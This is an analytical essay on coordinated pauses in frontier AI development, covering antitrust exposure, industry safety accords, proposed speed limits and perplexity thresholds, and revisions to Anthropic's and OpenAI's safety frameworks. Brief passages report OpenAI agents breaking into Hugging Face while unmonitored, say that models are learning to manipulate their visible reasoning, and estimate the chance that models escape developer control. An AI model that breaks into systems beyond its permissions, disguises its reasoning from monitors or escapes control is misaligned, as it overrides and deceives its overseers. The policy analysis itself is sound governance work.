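- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still reduces another's output.
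- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, the risk is greatest.

The features that make a pause reliable also increase the legal risk. In the first game, a company needs its rival to face a penalty for not stopping, and in the second, it needs evidence that the rival will stop. Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties can meet these needs, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

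Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the market. A company's lawyers could still advise against testing whether they would be, since a successful plaintiff can collect three times its losses and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials do not.

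*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the laboratories about antitrust scrutiny, and Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they permit. By June 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Under new guidance, a well-designed pause could be judged by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits and harms to competition, instead of being treated as automatically (per se) illegal. A law that required every developer to stop at a certain threshold would solve more of the problem, because companies that stopped to comply with it would not be conspiring.

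Felstead does not want a general exemption for AI developers. They have ordinary commercial reasons to limit competition, and they could use a broad safety exemption as cover for collusion.

### What developers have agreed

Developers have made three main agreements on safety. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

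| Agreement | What the companies promise | Is there a common trigger? | Who would pull it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | To set thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below them | No; each company chooses its own thresholds | Each company, for its own models |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | To exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities | No | Nobody; a company that receives a warning decides what to do |
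| White House accord, 2026 | To run internal controls and have others check them | No | Nobody; each company corrects its own problems |

The Seoul commitments come closest to an agreement to stop, since they include a promise not to build a model whose risks a company cannot control. But two companies with the same model could set different thresholds, so one could continue when the other had to stop. The Forum's arrangement could provide for notifying other developers, which is the third step of coordinated pausing, but not for the pause that should follow.

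The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. It sets out four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

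If Meta's auditor found that a model had broken into another company's computers, Meta would have to fix the problem. None of the four layers requires Meta to warn OpenAI or OpenAI to stop similar work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single method of testing, so two auditors could reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and those meetings might one day produce a common trigger. The accord also leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law.

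OpenAI has also made a unilateral promise to respond to a rival's progress. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes the company's charter, under which OpenAI would drop out of the race and help a rival that was nearing artificial general intelligence ahead of it, provided the rival shared its values and took safety seriously. OpenAI would have to judge whether the rival was safety-conscious and how close it was, even though it would have the most to lose by no longer competing.

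### The calls for a shared pace

In 2026, some AI developers began to ask for shared limits. On 4 June, Anthropic proposed that the leading companies find a coordinated way to pause development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). It thought a pause by one company would do little except change which company led. A credible pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

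Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of July. They asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Appealing to the government makes sense in the first game because a government can impose penalties that companies cannot impose on one another.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the July letter and published his own essay, *An Alien Mind*, on 6 September. According to The Next Web, he wants commitments such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to become widely mandated safety standards, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Companies' frameworks would then share triggers, though someone would first have to reconcile their definitions of danger. Pachocki also expects the pace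 of progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' step-by-step reasoning, and he thinks that method is becoming less dependable, partly because models are learning to manipulate their reasoning.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days later. It proposed three steps: embedded evaluators in every company, cooperation between democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI, and talks with China on safety while the United States kept its export controls. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Altman agreed, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. Only the first step asked companies to act immediately. A shared trigger would have to come from the second, and Amodei did not propose a specific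 one until the end of November.

### Amodei's speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and limits on how fast frontier AI as a whole advances. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Under the fifth principle, a law could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits if its safeguards had not improved to match.

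The speed limit has the most precise trigger. After finishing a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build a more capable one. Nobody would have to judge whether the model is dangerous, and the restriction would end automatically.

The wait would slow progress more as AI speeds up research. Suppose a company needs six months to develop each new model and can do nothing useful on the next one during the wait. A wait of two to three months stretches the cycle to eight or nine months, which slows progress by a quarter to a third. If automation cut the cycle to one month, the same wait would stretch it to three or four months and slow progress by two thirds to three quarters. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

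In practice, the effect would be smaller because a company could keep working with its previous model during the wait. It could also improve a model continuously and dispute whether a new one existed. The law would need to define "new model" in a way that a company couldn't avoid by changing a version number.

Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. It has also postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. InfoCom reports that Amodei ruled out a security incident as the reason. The postponement is evidence that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage without waiting for its rivals, but the much shorter voluntary wait suggests that it is less willing to accept the full restriction alone.

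Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". That view is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's offer in June. A reliable way to verify a pause would make one more feasible, but it would not address the objection that a pause is undesirable.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

A shared trigger needs a measurement that means the same thing at every company. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, Pachocki proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen.

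Suppose a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before seeing them. The geometric mean of these probabilities, which is the cube root of their product, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, so here it is 4, and the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and the table converts its values back into typical probabilities, assuming it uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

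| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, used on open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking results" |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but he expects them to be transformative |

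Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, with further limits to follow. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the present method of monitoring a model's reasoning.

Unlike a capability threshold, a perplexity threshold does not require anyone to foresee the danger. A company that tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons may miss an ability it never thought of, and Pachocki believes that new abilities emerge mainly as models get better at prediction, which perplexity measures. Perplexity has also remained informative since GPT-2, while researchers have had to keep replacing tests of particular skills. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was unsure that perplexity is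 the right measure but preferred it to computing power, the basis of the thresholds in American and European law. A company that finds a more efficient way to train can build a much stronger model without using more computing power.

A common limit on perplexity could be unfair because companies use different test data, which makes their scores hard to compare. If the limit were 0.70, the same model might be allowed at one company, where it scored 0.72, and forbidden at another, where it scored 0.68 because the test data was more repetitive. That difference of 0.04 is more than a quarter of the 0.15 gap between GPT-4 and the model with the mathematical results. A common test set would help if an outside body kept it secret so that developers couldn't train on it.

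Perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after the initial training, so a company that had reached the limit could also move its chips to reinforcement learning and keep making its models more capable.

Later limits are also hard to space. No model can predict a text perfectly, so perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows how low it is. Pachocki explains that as models approach this floor, each small drop in perplexity should bring a larger jump in ability. Limits set at equal intervals of perplexity would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability between safety checks.

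### What OpenAI's proposal leaves open

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for shared standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as people gained confidence in the safeguards. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the models.

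Altman and Brockman fear that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. A company could therefore pass every alignment test and still have to stop. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how much more intelligent than people AI should become.

Anthropic's three questions from June are a useful check on how complete the proposals are.

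| Proposal | What triggers the restriction? | What lifts it? | Who adjudicates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Completion of a new frontier model | The passing of 60 to 90 days | Not settled, though it would be a legal duty |
| Amodei's limits on the frontier | Capabilities beyond certain limits without matching safeguards; no numbers yet | Better safeguards | Not settled |
| Pachocki's common limits | Perplexity and other measurements; no agreed number | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Not settled |
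| Altman and Brockman's standards | Successive capability thresholds; no numbers yet | A demonstration that safeguards are sufficient | Not settled; the role of governments is open |

The missing adjudicator matters most for the last three, which depend on someone judging the safeguards. OpenAI itself expects that interpreting shared standards will require judgement, and Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes Altman's admission that this is "a high-level idea, and the details will matter a lot". If each company decided when its own safeguards were sufficient, they would share a threshold but still decide separately whether to stop.

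Pachocki's version also carries a legal risk. Competitors who promise one another not to build models beyond a certain limit are making the kind of formal agreement that Felstead considers most exposed to antitrust law. Amodei avoids this risk by asking for legislation, but he then has to persuade Congress.

### The case against slowing down together

InfoCom reports that President Trump's main argument for lighter rules is that China could catch up. He also warns that strict regulation would slow American progress. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

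The two-company game shows when this argument holds. In the second version, two American companies are willing to pause together because that is worth 3 to each, while proceeding alone is worth 2. If a Chinese developer gained ground during the pause and this reduced the value of pausing by more than 1 for each company, pausing together would be worth less than proceeding alone, and each would proceed even if it fully trusted the other. The argument's strength therefore depends on how far ahead the American companies are and how much of that lead a slowdown would use up.

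Amodei also wants to stay ahead of China but draws a different conclusion. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres, so that American developers could be more careful without falling behind. This makes sense if the controls work, but if they don't, a slowdown within the United States would have the consequence that Trump predicts. An agreement with China would reduce the competitive pressure directly, but Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei considers the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely. The planned hotline between the two governments for AI incidents could carry a warning but would not oblige either side to stop.

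Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model. Two weeks later he welcomed the White House accord because internal controls and several layers of audit should give people more confidence in each laboratory's technology. Others in the industry have also called for better engineering inside each company, with outside evaluators acting like financial auditors. This approach avoids the antitrust problem and needs no agreement on a common number. But Meta's care with its own model does nothing about a less careful rival, and the accord contains no penalty for one.

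Financial commitments also make a shared pause harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it over many years. A company with such commitments must keep paying for chips during a pause. It could use them to serve existing customers, but its investors put in money expecting growth.

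Some critics think that slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A permanent ban would be a shared trigger with no restart condition. It would remove the need to judge whether safeguards had become good enough, but someone would still have to decide which systems are too powerful. The political use of the word "superintelligence" won't make that easier. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. If that definition covered ordinary AI products, a ban that used the same term would cover them too.

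## How companies change their triggers under pressure

Until developers share a trigger, each writes its own and can change it. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times within five months. OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced further changes in August 2026. Several revisions made the rules stricter, but others narrowed or removed a duty before it could become burdensome.

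### Who may change a framework

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can object to a change but can't block it.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. As with a release, the chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board may reverse the decision. OpenAI has a separate procedure for its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties.

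| | Anthropic's RSP | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership or any of several senior managers |
| Who decides | Board | Chief executive or a designee | Not specified; the legal department oversees the process |
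| Who else has a say | The Trust, which the board consults | Safety Advisory Group, which advises; board, which may reverse | A committee of the nonprofit's board and the board of OpenAI's Irish company, which receive material changes "for oversight" |
| When the public learns of it | On or before the day it takes effect | No deadline | Up to 30 days after a material change |
| Is a change allowed during a model's assessment? | Nothing forbids it | Nothing forbids it | Nothing forbids it |

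None of these procedures requires advance notice. Anthropic could publish a looser threshold in the morning and apply it to a model that afternoon.

Anthropic's procedure is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. The chief executive and the officer can clear a model themselves, but they cannot change the rule for clearing it without the board. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes both decisions, so the framework constrains the chief executive only as far as directors are willing to step in.

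A company can also change what a rule means without amending it. Anthropic's officer proposes amendments and also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application." In 2024, Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks its policy specified for testing whether a model could work autonomously. It thought the new test was better, but later acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.

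### Exit clauses

An exit clause lets a developer loosen its own requirements in circumstances it has described in advance. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". The second, from October 2024, also allowed it if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, which is a much more ordinary event.

Both versions kept the main commitment. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The exit clause was an exception, and Anthropic would have had to explain why it applied.

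OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
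- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom. It sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but that minimum depends on the least careful rival. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI scores 8 while its rivals score 7, 6 and 2. The clause would let OpenAI drop to just above 2 if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. OpenAI makes that judgement itself, and it would also have to assess a competitor's safeguards, which it can rarely inspect.

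OpenAI can take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. Read literally, this allows a rival's carelessness to influence an ordinary release decision without public acknowledgement. It is unclear how much weight the group gives this factor.

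### When the exception became the rule

Anthropic's rewrite of 24 February 2026 went further than an exit clause by dropping the company's promise to stop whenever its safeguards are inadequate. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must delay developing and releasing a "highly capable" model if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one too. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research, which is far above the level that present safeguards were written for.

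Anthropic makes further commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following its industry-wide recommendations. In both cases, Anthropic's duty depends on what its rivals are doing, and it accepts that it often won't have enough information to know.

This change means that uncertainty about rivals now favours carrying on, whereas it used to favour stopping. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model with inadequate safeguards, and estimates a 40% chance that OpenAI will have a similar model within three months. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a duty to stop unless it could justify an exception. Under the new one, it has no duty to delay, because a 40% chance means there is no clear evidence of a lead.

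Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the policy does not require it. A voluntary pause has the same safety benefit as a required one, but if the company decides against pausing, employees, directors and outsiders can no longer point to a broken promise.

### Marginal risk as a reason to proceed

These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Low marginal risk can be a sound reason to proceed. If anyone can already get dangerous instructions from a competitor's model, a company that withholds them from its own customers may protect nobody.

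The reasoning is harder to accept when two companies use it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year if both companies keep their safeguards, 10% if only one does, and 10.5% if neither does. Once the first company has dropped its safeguards, the second can drop its own and add only half a percentage point to the risk. The first can then justify leaving its safeguards off in the same way, because restoring them alone would lower the risk by only half a point. Together the companies have raised the risk by 9.5 points, even though each one's marginal contribution is small.

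The marginal-risk argument is also weaker for some dangers than others. An attacker who wants help needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds little risk. But each model that might escape its developer's control adds a separate risk, even if another developer has already been reckless. If each of two models has an independent 2% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, nearly double the risk from one model.

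Anthropic has attached conditions to this kind of argument. If it determines that the industry's systems pose a high absolute risk, and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must publicly explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

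If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This gives the Trust a veto that it lacks over ordinary releases. The veto improves oversight because it applies when management would have most reason to excuse itself. However, someone has to decide whether marginal risk played a major role, and if management does, it can influence whether the Trust gets its veto.

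### Anthropic's revisions from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic publishes summaries of its revisions, so outsiders can follow the policy's history fairly closely. The table covers the seven revisions from October 2024 to May 2026.

| Revision | Main changes | Effect on the company's duties |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, version 2.0 | Longer interval between evaluations; wider exit clause | Looser |
| March 2025, version 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two; thresholds to be re-examined whenever safeguards are upgraded | Mostly tighter |
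| May 2025, version 2.2 | More kinds of insider excluded from the security standard | Looser |
| February 2026, version 3.0 | General commitment to pause dropped; Risk Reports and published safety goals added | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure |
| 2 April 2026, version 3.1 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold; freedom to pause made explicit | Little change |
| 29 April 2026, version 3.2 | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
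| May 2026, version 3.3 | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons revised; different rules on reports about single models | Unclear |

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between required evaluations from three months to six, after a minor breach in which it completed one set three days late. The company said the delay had allowed staff to test the models more thoroughly, and that it had changed the interval so they would not have to rush. The concern was reasonable, since a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability. But a one-week grace period would have covered a three-day delay, whereas the new rule allowed about three more months.

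Anthropic found three other shortcomings in the same review. One concerned the autonomy test, and another concerned techniques that staff had left out of some evaluations. The third was that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the required safety margin. The policy required evaluations to detect danger well in advance, with a sixfold buffer for further scaling of the model. Anthropic decided that nobody could yet predict capabilities reliably enough to establish that margin.

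Anthropic altered or clarified the policy in three of the four cases, including the late evaluations. In the fourth, the missing techniques, it mainly changed its practice, by tracking the gaps. A breach of the policy was therefore at least as likely to change the rule as to change what staff did. That doesn't make the revisions wrong, since a company should not keep a requirement that nobody knows how to meet.

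The revision of 14 May 2025 was shorter but potentially more important. It changed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which sets protections for Anthropic's more dangerous models, including measures against theft of their weights. The standard had excluded from its scope only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who were both very skilled and under a government's control. The new version excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised.

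The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to protect against a skilled engineer who planned to sell a model for money without any government's involvement, or an employee with ordinary skills whom a foreign government had blackmailed. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4. That month it also activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

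In February 2026, Anthropic also replaced the junior-researcher threshold that it had struggled to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. Under Version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches double its normal rate and it is plausible that automated research is largely responsible.

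Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding condition because gains multiply from year to year. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power together make training nine times as effective in a normal year, so two years of progress in one would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). A model that replaced every junior researcher but still needed senior staff to direct it would have crossed the old threshold but might not cross the new one.

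Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder consequences, might be sensible. A separate threshold already covers part of the gap, applying to models that have extensive access to sensitive systems and could plausibly sabotage them. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such models make a strong argument against sabotage. It expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

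Anthropic's revision of its chemical and biological threshold on 26 May 2026 is harder to classify. The threshold introduced in March 2025 covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Under version 3.4, it covers models that can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording is more specific, which should make it easier to test, but it also seems to exclude a model that speeds up a team's work considerably without replacing the specialist. Anthropic said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern".

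### What the timing can prove

The May 2026 revision took effect two weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. This timing, together with the security change before Claude Opus 4, might suggest that the company adjusts its rules so that it can release new models.

Coincidence is a serious alternative explanation because Anthropic releases models often. Suppose it released one every 60 days and revised its policy on random dates. Each revision would have a 14 in 60 chance, about 23%, of falling in the two weeks before a release. With eight revisions, the chance of at least two falling in that window is about 59%. The 60-day interval is invented, but the example shows that two revisions shortly before releases are weak evidence of a connection.

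The dates could also be connected for innocent reasons. Staff may discover that a definition is ambiguous only when they try to apply it to a nearly finished model, or a company may want to clarify its rules before a new model makes them important. But a company that wanted to avoid an expensive safeguard would change its rules at the same point, so the timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

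Anthropic could provide more information by assessing the new model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results. If the results agreed, the revision made no difference to that release. If the model crossed only the old threshold, the revision removed a duty, regardless of intent. Anthropic's published summaries of the two May revisions contain no such comparison.

### OpenAI's framework and its unfinished rewrite

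OpenAI has changed its framework less often than Anthropic, but has made larger changes. The April 2025 version removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its operations, and kept only High and Critical. It also introduced five criteria for deciding which dangers receive thresholds. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

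Under these criteria, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, such as using models to influence elections. It argued that this danger needed society-wide responses and moved it to other policies. It made nuclear and radiological weapons a "research category", a danger that it studies but has no threshold for, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

A company can't use a trigger that it has no way of checking, but leaving out a danger because it can't be measured doesn't make the danger any smaller. OpenAI also moved "long-range autonomy" into the research categories. This is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

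A formal threshold might not have prevented the break-in, because a threshold is of little use if nobody suspects that the model might reach it. OpenAI already required an additional safeguards report on misalignment for models with High or Critical capabilities. But Constantin reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do.

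The April 2025 version also did not specify which safeguards would end a halt at the Critical level, as AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

Circumstances changed before this plan could be carried out. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised only to "evolve" the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical under the existing framework and set out the necessary safeguards in the same announcement.

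OpenAI therefore worked out what the trigger required while it was assessing the first model to reach it. The new requirements were strict and caused delays, and they filled a gap rather than lowering an existing standard. But the same people could have chosen weaker safeguards without contradicting any earlier text.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has completed the rewrite. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still referred to the April 2025 version on 27 October. By then, Critical-rated models had become part of OpenAI's ordinary business. That day, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra to subscribers and developers. It is a cheap model that the company recommends for tasks such as entering invoices into accounting software, but it has the same rating as Astra and keeps the protections built for Astra. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical'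 cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI gave the rating to a third model, built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers.

This could mean that the framework worked, since OpenAI developed safeguards for the first Critical model and could then reuse them. It could also mean that a level once associated with halting development now hardly slows a release. Which is true depends on how well the safeguards work, and the rating doesn't show that.

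Meanwhile, OpenAI has tightened its practice outside the framework, in blog posts on the 30-minute rule, safety cases and reviews before internal use.

OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team in late July and divided responsibility for biological and cyber risks among other teams, the Financial Times reported. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of OpenAI's framework, had assigned the technical work to that team. OpenAI still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Spreading the work could bring safety expertise closer to the people who build the models, but it leaves no single team whose main job is to notice when a threshold is near.

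### Four kinds of pressure

Competition has had the clearest effect on the written rules. It is the stated reason for OpenAI's clause on rivals and a central reason for Anthropic's rewrite, and both changes loosened the company's requirements for itself. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its commitment because of a problem it expected, before learning how hard the commitment would be to keep.

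Measurement problems led Anthropic to abandon a safety margin it could not calculate, but also to make its definition of faster AI progress more precise after readers pointed out that it was ambiguous. Anthropic gives biology as its main example of a threshold that proved hard to apply. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results arrive.

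Incidents have mostly led companies to make their rules stricter. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and isolated its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in, and it announced changes to the framework less than a month after disclosing that its agents were responsible. After an incident, people can see the harm that weak rules allow, at least for a while. The influence of an approaching release is the hardest to establish, since a company is unlikely to give it as a reason for changing its rules.

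### Whether a trigger that its owner can change is a commitment

Critics of self-regulation object that a promise means little if the company that made it can cancel it. How strong this objection is depends on what cancelling costs. Suppose a company would lose $200 million by complying with a trigger and $50 million, in reputation and staff morale, by amending it. Amending would save the company $150 million. If complying cost only $20 million, it would comply. On this view, a company follows its triggers when the safeguards are cheap and amends them when the safeguards are expensive, which is when a commitment would be most valuable.

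Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, by its own account at a reasonable cost. It rewrote its policy before reaching the higher levels, whose requirements it thought it might be unable to meet alone. The original if-then formula, as Karnofsky put it, called for a delay if the safeguards were not ready. The rewrite removed the delay for most situations.

But the history also fits Anthropic's explanation that some of the requirements were impossible to meet. The company cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily. It argues that this would have kept the commitment in name but defeated its purpose, and that admitting the problem was more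 honest.

This is a good reason to stop promising a level of security that no company can reach, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, because a company can always pause even if it can't build the safeguard. Anthropic's main dispute is over whether pausing alone would do any good. In the two-company game, it might not if the rival continues. Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work in 2026 without obviously losing their position, so the rewrite could probably have kept a promise to make short or narrow pauses.

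Williams and Freund prefer openness to promises that a company won't keep, but they note that the first RSP committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. If Anthropic would have broken that promise anyway, withdrawing it in advance lets governments and rivals know not to rely on it.

A company that replaces a binding promise with a goal can lose the promise's influence on its own staff. Anthropic says the old RSP forced it to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and that this led to better filters against biological misuse. Its published safety goals are supposed to have the same effect, and it promises to grade its own progress and not to lower a goal merely because it missed it. But missing a goal, though embarrassing, doesn't delay a release, so staff who need more time or money for a safeguard have lost their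 most persuasive argument, that the model can't launch without it.

A policy can have value even if the company that wrote it can amend it. Legislatures can repeal their own laws, and most people still regard those laws as binding until they do. But repealing a law usually takes public debate and the agreement of people with different interests. The harder it is for a company to change its policy without similar debate and agreement, the more the policy resembles a law.

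### Making it harder to loosen a trigger

A company could require a waiting period before any change that loosens its policy takes effect. Suppose a pause costs $5 million a day and the waiting period is 90 days from the announcement. If the company needs 60 days to build the missing safeguard, amending the policy saves nothing, because the pause will end before the new rule applies. If it needs 200 days, amending still saves 110 days, or $550 million. The waiting period therefore removes the financial incentive to loosen the policy when the company can build the safeguard quickly, but only reduces it when the safeguard takes much longer.

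Companies should be able to tighten their triggers without waiting, but someone then has to decide whether a change is looser or stricter. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite loosened some rules and tightened others. The company could avoid disputes over how to classify such a change by following both the old and new versions for 90 days, with each model having to satisfy whichever rule was stricter in its case.

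A ban on loosening the rules during an assessment would deal with the suspicion about timing. Taken literally, though, it might prevent any change, because a large developer is nearly always testing something. It would be more practical to judge each model by the rules in force when its training began, unless later rules were stricter. Claude Fable 5 would then have faced the chemical and biological threshold in force before 26 May, assuming its training had begun by then, and later models could have used the new one. If a threshold proved unworkable during training, an outside body could grant an exception.

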